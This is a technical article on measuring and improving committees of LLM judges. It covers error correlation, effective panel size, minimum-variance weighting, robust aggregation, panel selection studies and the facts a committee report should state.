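A good plan is to label a random sample first, then add labels where they are most useful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar two-stage plan to measure one judge's error rates. It starts with about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then divides the remaining labels to make the final interval as short as possible.

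Of Kohli's 1,000 items, 319 had unanimous votes and 681 had split votes. With a budget for 200 labels, an evaluator could first label a random sample of 120 items, which would contain about 38 unanimous and 82 split items. The other 80 labels could go to more unanimous items, also chosen at random, for a total of about 118 unanimous items.

Unanimous items are now over-represented, so each labelled item needs a weight:

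weight = items in the group / labelled items in the group

The weight is 319/118 = 2.7 for each labelled unanimous item and 681/82 = 8.3 for each labelled split item. If 11 of the 118 unanimous verdicts are wrong, they represent about 11 × 2.7 = 30 of the 1,000 items, or 3.0%. The unweighted share would be nearly twice as high, at 11/200 = 5.5%. The same weights apply to every count used in the error correlation, including each member's errors and each pair's joint errors. The bootstrap for the interval should resample unanimous and split items separately.

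Compared with labeling 200 randomly chosen items, this plan cuts the standard error of the rate of unanimous mistakes from about 1.2 to 0.8 percentage points, but it makes estimates for split items about 30% less precise.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the measure. The most precise estimate of a rate comes from labelling each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the outcome within it. For the accuracy of the majority vote, this formula gives unanimous items about 22% of the labels, less than their 32% share of the items, because it is much less certain that the majority is right when the vote is split. Extra labels should therefore go to split items for estimating the majority's accuracy, and to unanimous items for estimating how often every member makes the same mistake.

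## Choosing and weighting members to raise the effective number

An error matrix describes the existing committee and can also guide the organisers in adding members, dropping them, or giving some more weight than others.

### What one more member adds

Suppose k members average their scores, and their average error has variance V. A candidate's own error has variance s² and a covariance of C with the committee's average error. If the candidate joins with an equal share, the new average error has variance

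(k²V + 2kC + s²) / (k + 1)²

This is below V only if 2kC + s² is less than (2k + 1)V. That sum includes the candidate's error variance once and the covariance 2k times. So as a committee grows, a new member's accuracy matters less compared with whether the member errs on different items from the others.

Take three judges whose errors have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5, so that V is 0.667, and two candidates for a fourth place:

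| Candidate | Error variance | Error correlation with each judge | Variance of the average error after joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.660 |
| Less accurate | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.561 |

Adding the more accurate candidate barely reduces the committee's variance. Adding the other reduces it by about a sixth, even though that candidate has nearly twice the error variance. It would remain the better choice as long as the correlation between its errors and each judge's stayed below about 0.42.

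n_eff is a poor guide to this choice. Adding the more accurate candidate lowers n_eff from 1.50 to 1.44 although the committee's average improves slightly, because the average member, which is the benchmark, improves too. It is safer to compare candidates by the variance of the average error, or by the accuracy of the vote.

If the organisers can set the candidate's weight, a candidate of any accuracy can help if C is less than V, because a small weight w changes the variance by about 2w(C − V).

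Adding two members to a committee of odd size changes the result of a yes-or-no vote only when the majority leads by one vote and both new members side with the minority. The gain in accuracy is the share of items where a one-vote majority is wrong and both new members are right, minus the share where a one-vote majority is right and both are wrong. Even two excellent judges don't improve the committee's accuracy if they agree with the majority on every item decided by one vote.

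### Weights that minimise the variance

Give member j a weight w_j, with all the weights adding up to 1. The combined error is w₁e₁ + … + w_k e_k. At the lowest possible variance, moving a little weight from one member to another makes no difference, so every member's error must have the same covariance with the combined error. If S is the table of covariances between members' errors, this means that Sw has the same value in every row, and

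w = S⁻¹1 / (1ᵀS⁻¹1)

where 1 is a column of ones. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, credit the method to Bates and Granger, who worked it out for pairs of forecasts in 1969, and to Newbold and Granger, who extended it to larger sets in 1974.

Suppose three equally accurate judges, A, B and C, each have an error variance of 1. The errors of A and B correlate at 0.8, and C's errors are uncorrelated with theirs. With equal weights, the average error has variance (3 + 2 × 0.8)/9 = 0.511, so n_eff is 1.96. If A and B instead each have weight a, and C has weight 1 − 2a, then A's and B's errors each have covariance a + 0.8a = 1.8a with the combined error, and C's has covariance 1 − 2a. The variance is lowest when these covariances are equal, which gives a = 0.263 and weights of about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47. The variance falls to 0.474 and n_eff rises to 2.11, because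 A and B together are worth 2/1.8 = 1.11 independent judges and C is worth 1.

#### Negative weights

The best weight for a member can be negative. Suppose judge A's errors have a standard deviation of 1, judge B's have a standard deviation of 2, and the two correlate at 0.8. The formula gives A a weight of 1.33 and B a weight of −0.33, and the combined error variance is 0.8, compared with 1 for A alone. B's errors are mostly an exaggerated version of A's. When B scores an answer higher than A does, A's score is probably too high, and the weights correct for this by subtracting a third of the difference from A's score. With two judges, the less accurate one gets a negative weight whenever the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.5 here.

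Such a weight is correct if the covariances are correct. But if B's errors stop being larger versions of A's, perhaps after a model update, the weight adds error instead of cancelling it.

#### Why estimated weights are unstable

Two equally accurate judges whose errors correlate at 0.9 should each have a weight of one half. The weights depend on the difference between the judges' errors, which is small at this correlation, so a little noise in the estimates can change the weights a lot. If the estimated variances are 1.1 and 0.9 instead of 1, and the covariance is still 0.9, the formula gives all the weight to the judge with the lower variance. With 50 labelled items, the standard error of each weight is about 0.3, so estimates anywhere from −0.1 to 1.1 would be unsurprising.

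For normally distributed errors with a mean of zero, estimating the weights of k members from n items raises the variance on new items, on average, by a fraction

(k − 1) / (n − k)

above what the true best weights would achieve. In the example with judges A, B and C, equal weights cost only 7.9% more variance than the best weights. Estimated weights therefore do worse than equal ones until there are about 28 labelled items. For nine judges and 50 items the penalty is 20%, and for nine judges and 1,000 items it is under 1%.

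Simple averages of forecasts have repeatedly beaten combinations whose weights should be better in theory, which forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues note that an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data in the M4 forecasting competition, against far more elaborate methods. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) recounts Smith and Wallis's 2009 explanation that estimating the weights adds noise and gains little if the best weights are equal or nearly so. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that estimated weights can be further from the true best weights than equal weights are, and that the relation between forecasters' errors may change over time. *Learning from Forecast Errors* (2020) points out that a combination with estimated weights is not guaranteed to beat even the individual forecasts.

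A compromise is to average similar members first and then average the group results, as Dudley and Eisenberg suggest for disease forecasts. For judges A, B and C, this gives weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 and an n_eff of 2.105, almost the same as the best possible 2.111. The method requires knowing which members are similar, but not their exact covariances.

#### When a member breaks down

Minimum-variance weights assume that a member's errors keep the same pattern, but language-model judges sometimes fail outright. In *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), the smallest judge gave unreadable replies on 33% of the samples in one collection, and the software recorded each as a score of zero. If two judges give 4 out of 5 and a third is recorded as 0, the mean is 2.7.

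A committee can combine its scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores, instead of the mean. When each judge gives a single score, this is the ordinary median. With three judges, it can withstand one broken judge but not two. In tests with artificially corrupted scores, it did about 19% better than the mean when scores jumped to the ends of the scale, and far better when corrupted scores could be arbitrarily large. The mean did better under ordinary random noise.

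### Tests of weighting on real judges

Kohli compared four ways of combining the nine judges' votes. Accuracy weights count each judge's vote in proportion to its accuracy. Correlation-based weights apply the minimum-variance formula to the table of phi coefficients. For both, Kohli set the weights on one group of labelled items and scored the result on another.

| Percentage of items right | MNLI-m | SNLI | αNLI | RewardBench |
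|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Accuracy weights | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Correlation-based weights | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |

Kohli measures how much of the gap between the majority vote and simulated independent voting each method closes. The most that either Dawid and Skene's method or accuracy weighting closed was 11%, on αNLI. Correlation-based weights closed 21% on RewardBench and helped a little on MNLI-m and SNLI, but lost 2.5 points on αNLI. The best single judge beat all four methods on every task except MNLI-m.

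The failure of accuracy weighting is weak evidence against weighting in general, because these weights could hardly change anything. On MNLI-m, the accuracies of the four best judges add up to 2.78 and those of the other five to 3.30, so four judges can never outvote five. The weights could only break ties, of which there were 11, and the gain of 0.2 points amounts to two items.

Kohli attributes the loss on αNLI to overfitting, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With nine judges and about 800 items for setting their weights, the formula above gives a penalty of only around 1% of the variance. The loss may also arise because phi coefficients don't measure how often a judge is wrong, so an unreliable judge with unusual errors can receive a large weight. For right-or-wrong verdicts, even the full covariance table describes only how errors vary, so the weights need to be checked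 against the accuracy of the resulting vote.

### Choosing a smaller panel

Dropping a judge is a cruder version of reweighting. Kohli removed each of the nine in turn and recomputed the results on MNLI-m:

| Judge removed | Its error rate | Change in n_eff | Change in panel accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.4% | −0.04 | +1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7% | −0.01 | +0.9 |
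| Mistral Large 3 | 33.8% | +0.02 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | −0.08 | +0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | +0.01 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.1% | +0.02 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.2% | −0.13 | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.9% | −0.05 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2% | −0.08 | −0.5 |

Six of the nine removals raised accuracy, but three of those six lowered n_eff, including the removal of Gemini, which raised accuracy the most. The changes are small. The gain from removing Gemini has an interval of 0.1 to 2.6 points, and luck probably inflates this gain because it is the largest of nine.

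A well-chosen small panel can nearly match the n_eff of a larger one. The five-judge panel with the highest n_eff reached 2.17, compared with 2.18 for all nine judges and 1.96 for the average panel of five. Taking the best judge from each company gave only 1.93.

#### Replacing strong judges with weaker ones

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* tested selection far more thoroughly. Li, Yu and Li scored every possible panel of five (201,376 panels) and of seven (about 3.4 million) from pools of 32 judges, on the three ChaosNLI tasks and a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. For all eight combinations of dataset and panel size, at least one panel beat the panel of the most accurate judges on both accuracy and spectral diversity (the human-equivalent size based on the participation ratio).

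Replacing at most two members raised both accuracy and spectral diversity. Among the swaps that raised accuracy, choosing those that maximised spectral diversity increased diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Choosing swaps only to maximise accuracy increased accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points and diversity by 11% to 41%.

On SNLI, for example, the five most accurate models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5, two Qwen models and GLM 5.1. The diversity rule replaced Gemini and one Qwen model, ranked first and fourth, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, ranked 30th and last. The panel's accuracy rose from 86.9% to 87.1%. It also matched the spread of human answers better, and its human-equivalent size, measured by distributional error, rose by 31%. This result illustrates the earlier example of the less accurate fourth judge with real models.

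However, Li, Yu and Li chose and scored these panels on the same items. A gain of 0.1 to 1.1 points is between one and eleven items in 1,000, and the best of several thousand candidate panels could easily gain that much by chance. The gains in diversity are larger and harder to attribute to chance, but some of them may also shrink on new items. Li, Yu and Li also searched for the most diverse panel of any size. When they used all the αNLI items, the best panel exceeded the full 32 judges by 0.46 simulated people. When they generated candidates on half the items and evaluated them on the other half, the median gain fell to 0.04. On MNLI-m and SNLI, most of the gain remained. Even that test was lenient, because they also used the second half of the items to choose the panel's size.

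#### Selection by information

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, kept the test items separate. They choose members by mutual information, which measures how much a set of verdicts reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. The procedure starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the one that tells most about the answer given the verdicts already available. They prove that if errors are independent, the best panel is simply the most accurate models. If errors are dependent but equally likely for both answers,

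gain from a new model = (information about the answer) − (overlap with earlier verdicts) + (overlap with earlier errors)

The last term is positive because a rule that accounts for the members' error patterns can make use of a predictable mistake, much as a negative weight does. A plain majority vote can't, so the benefit depends on the rule that combines the verdicts.

The main test used 4,183 medical questions converted to yes-or-no items, with 80% of them used to choose among 12 models. On the remaining items, the five selected models were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On general-knowledge questions, six selected models were wrong 14.1% of the time, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate. These gains are modest. The best single model was wrong on about 17% of the medical items and 15% of the general-knowledge questions.

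Seeking difference for its own sake worked less well. A rule that used only the first two terms soon added Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, which were right on about two thirds of the medical items, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. Each of the five models chosen by the information-based rule was right on at least 72% of the items.

Using all 13 models was worse still: together they were wrong on about 17.1% of the general-knowledge items, more than the best model alone. The combining rule uses how often each pattern of verdicts went with each answer, and 13 yes-or-no verdicts can form 8,192 patterns, more than the 8,000 items available to learn from.

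Turkmen and colleagues also give a formula that shows how accuracy trades against correlation. In a very large committee of equally accurate members with normally distributed hidden scores, the lowest possible error rate is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) / √r)

where q is each member's error rate and r is the tetrachoric correlation between members. Members who are right 75% of the time with r = 0.55 can't get below 18.2%. Members who are right only 70% of the time with r = 0.30 can reach 16.9%.

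### Where to look for different errors

Selection can only use differences the candidates already have. The COVID-19 forecasts that Dudley and Eisenberg examined differed little, and combining them barely improved on the best single model. From April 2020 to November 2021, 28 models contributed to the combined forecast. Its average error was 66% of that of a naive forecast, which assumes the latest figure will continue. The best single model's error was 67% of the naive forecast's, and the median model's was 87%.

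At the mean error correlation of 0.60, the design-effect formula implies that 28 models are equivalent to 1.63 independent ones. That would reduce the typical error to about 78% of a single model's. The median model's figure was 87%, and 78% of that is 68%, which is close to the result. The match is rough because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the accuracy from forecasts of deaths. Dudley and Eisenberg found that the models fell into about four groups, with a mean correlation of 0.91 within each. The combination was still useful because nobody knew in advance which model would be best.

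**Other model families** are the best-measured source of difference. In *SynthAVE*, judges from different families had less correlated errors than one model with different prompts. Panels of three families with three prompts each were right on 93.7% of products on average. All seven families, with 21 judges, reached 95.2%, though the panel had helped to set the answer key. The benefit is smaller once a panel is already mixed. Li, Yu and Li compared random panels of nine with panels limited to one judge per provider. With the limit, the median human-equivalent size by spectral diversity was unchanged on MNLI-m and rose by only about 0.1 on the other two ChaosNLI tasks.

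**Giving members different evidence** has less direct support. For disease forecasts, Dudley and Eisenberg recommend adding data on wastewater, mobility or internet searches to the counts that most models share, but they did not measure how much this would lower the correlation between models. *SpecLook* found that sharing a view of the image made two models' errors more alike.

**Other methods** include running the code that a judge would otherwise only read, or checking a proof by computer. A test suite goes wrong when it omits a case, and a proof checker goes wrong when the theorem is misstated. These failures depend little on persuasive style or the order of two answers, so there is good reason to expect different errors from those of a judge that only reads. The panels of Kohli and of Li, Yu and Li contained no such member, so their results don't measure the effect of adding one. A classifier-like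 judge shared most of its confident errors with ordinary language models, so a different design isn't enough if the judge still reads the same text and instructions.

A check of this kind also shouldn't count as just one vote in ten, because nine judges who approve a program should not outvote a valid test that shows it fails.

Adding people to a panel of models seems promising, but the evidence is indirect. Kohli's study simulated its human panels, and the studies of peer review compared scores and criticisms, not errors. Suppose a person is as accurate as each of Kohli's nine judges, and the person's errors correlate with each judge's at 0.2, a value chosen for illustration. As a tenth member with equal weight, the person would raise n_eff from 2.18 to 2.39, while a tenth judge like the others would add about 0.03. With the best weight for the person, 24% of the total, n_eff would reach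 2.53. Measuring the real correlation would require people to judge a few hundred of the items the models judged, with both scored against an answer key that neither produced.

### What a report on a committee should state

Readers need six facts to judge a committee's result. The table lists these facts for Kohli's panel on MNLI-m, with a Clopper–Pearson interval for β.

| To state | Example |
|---|---|
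| Size and members | Nine judges from seven companies |
| Each member's error rate | 28.2% (Qwen3-32B) to 35.6% (GPT-4o-mini), listed by judge |
| n_eff, with an interval | 2.18 (2.07 to 2.31), from the mean phi coefficient |
| All-wrong rate (β), with an interval | 5.1% (3.8% to 6.7%) |
| Source of the items | 1,000 ChaosNLI items, in equal parts from low, medium and high human disagreement |
| Answer key | The label that most of 100 annotators chose |

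The separate error rates let readers see whether one member alone would have done as well as the committee. The entry for items should also record whether the same items were used to choose the members or set their weights, and the entry for the key should record whether any member helped write it.

Kohli suggests treating results with caution when n_eff is less than half the number of judges. This rule is stricter for large panels than for small ones, so n_eff itself is more informative than its ratio to panel size. For example, three judges with an error correlation of 0.45 pass with an n_eff of 1.58, while nine judges with a correlation of 0.2 fail with an n_eff of 3.46.
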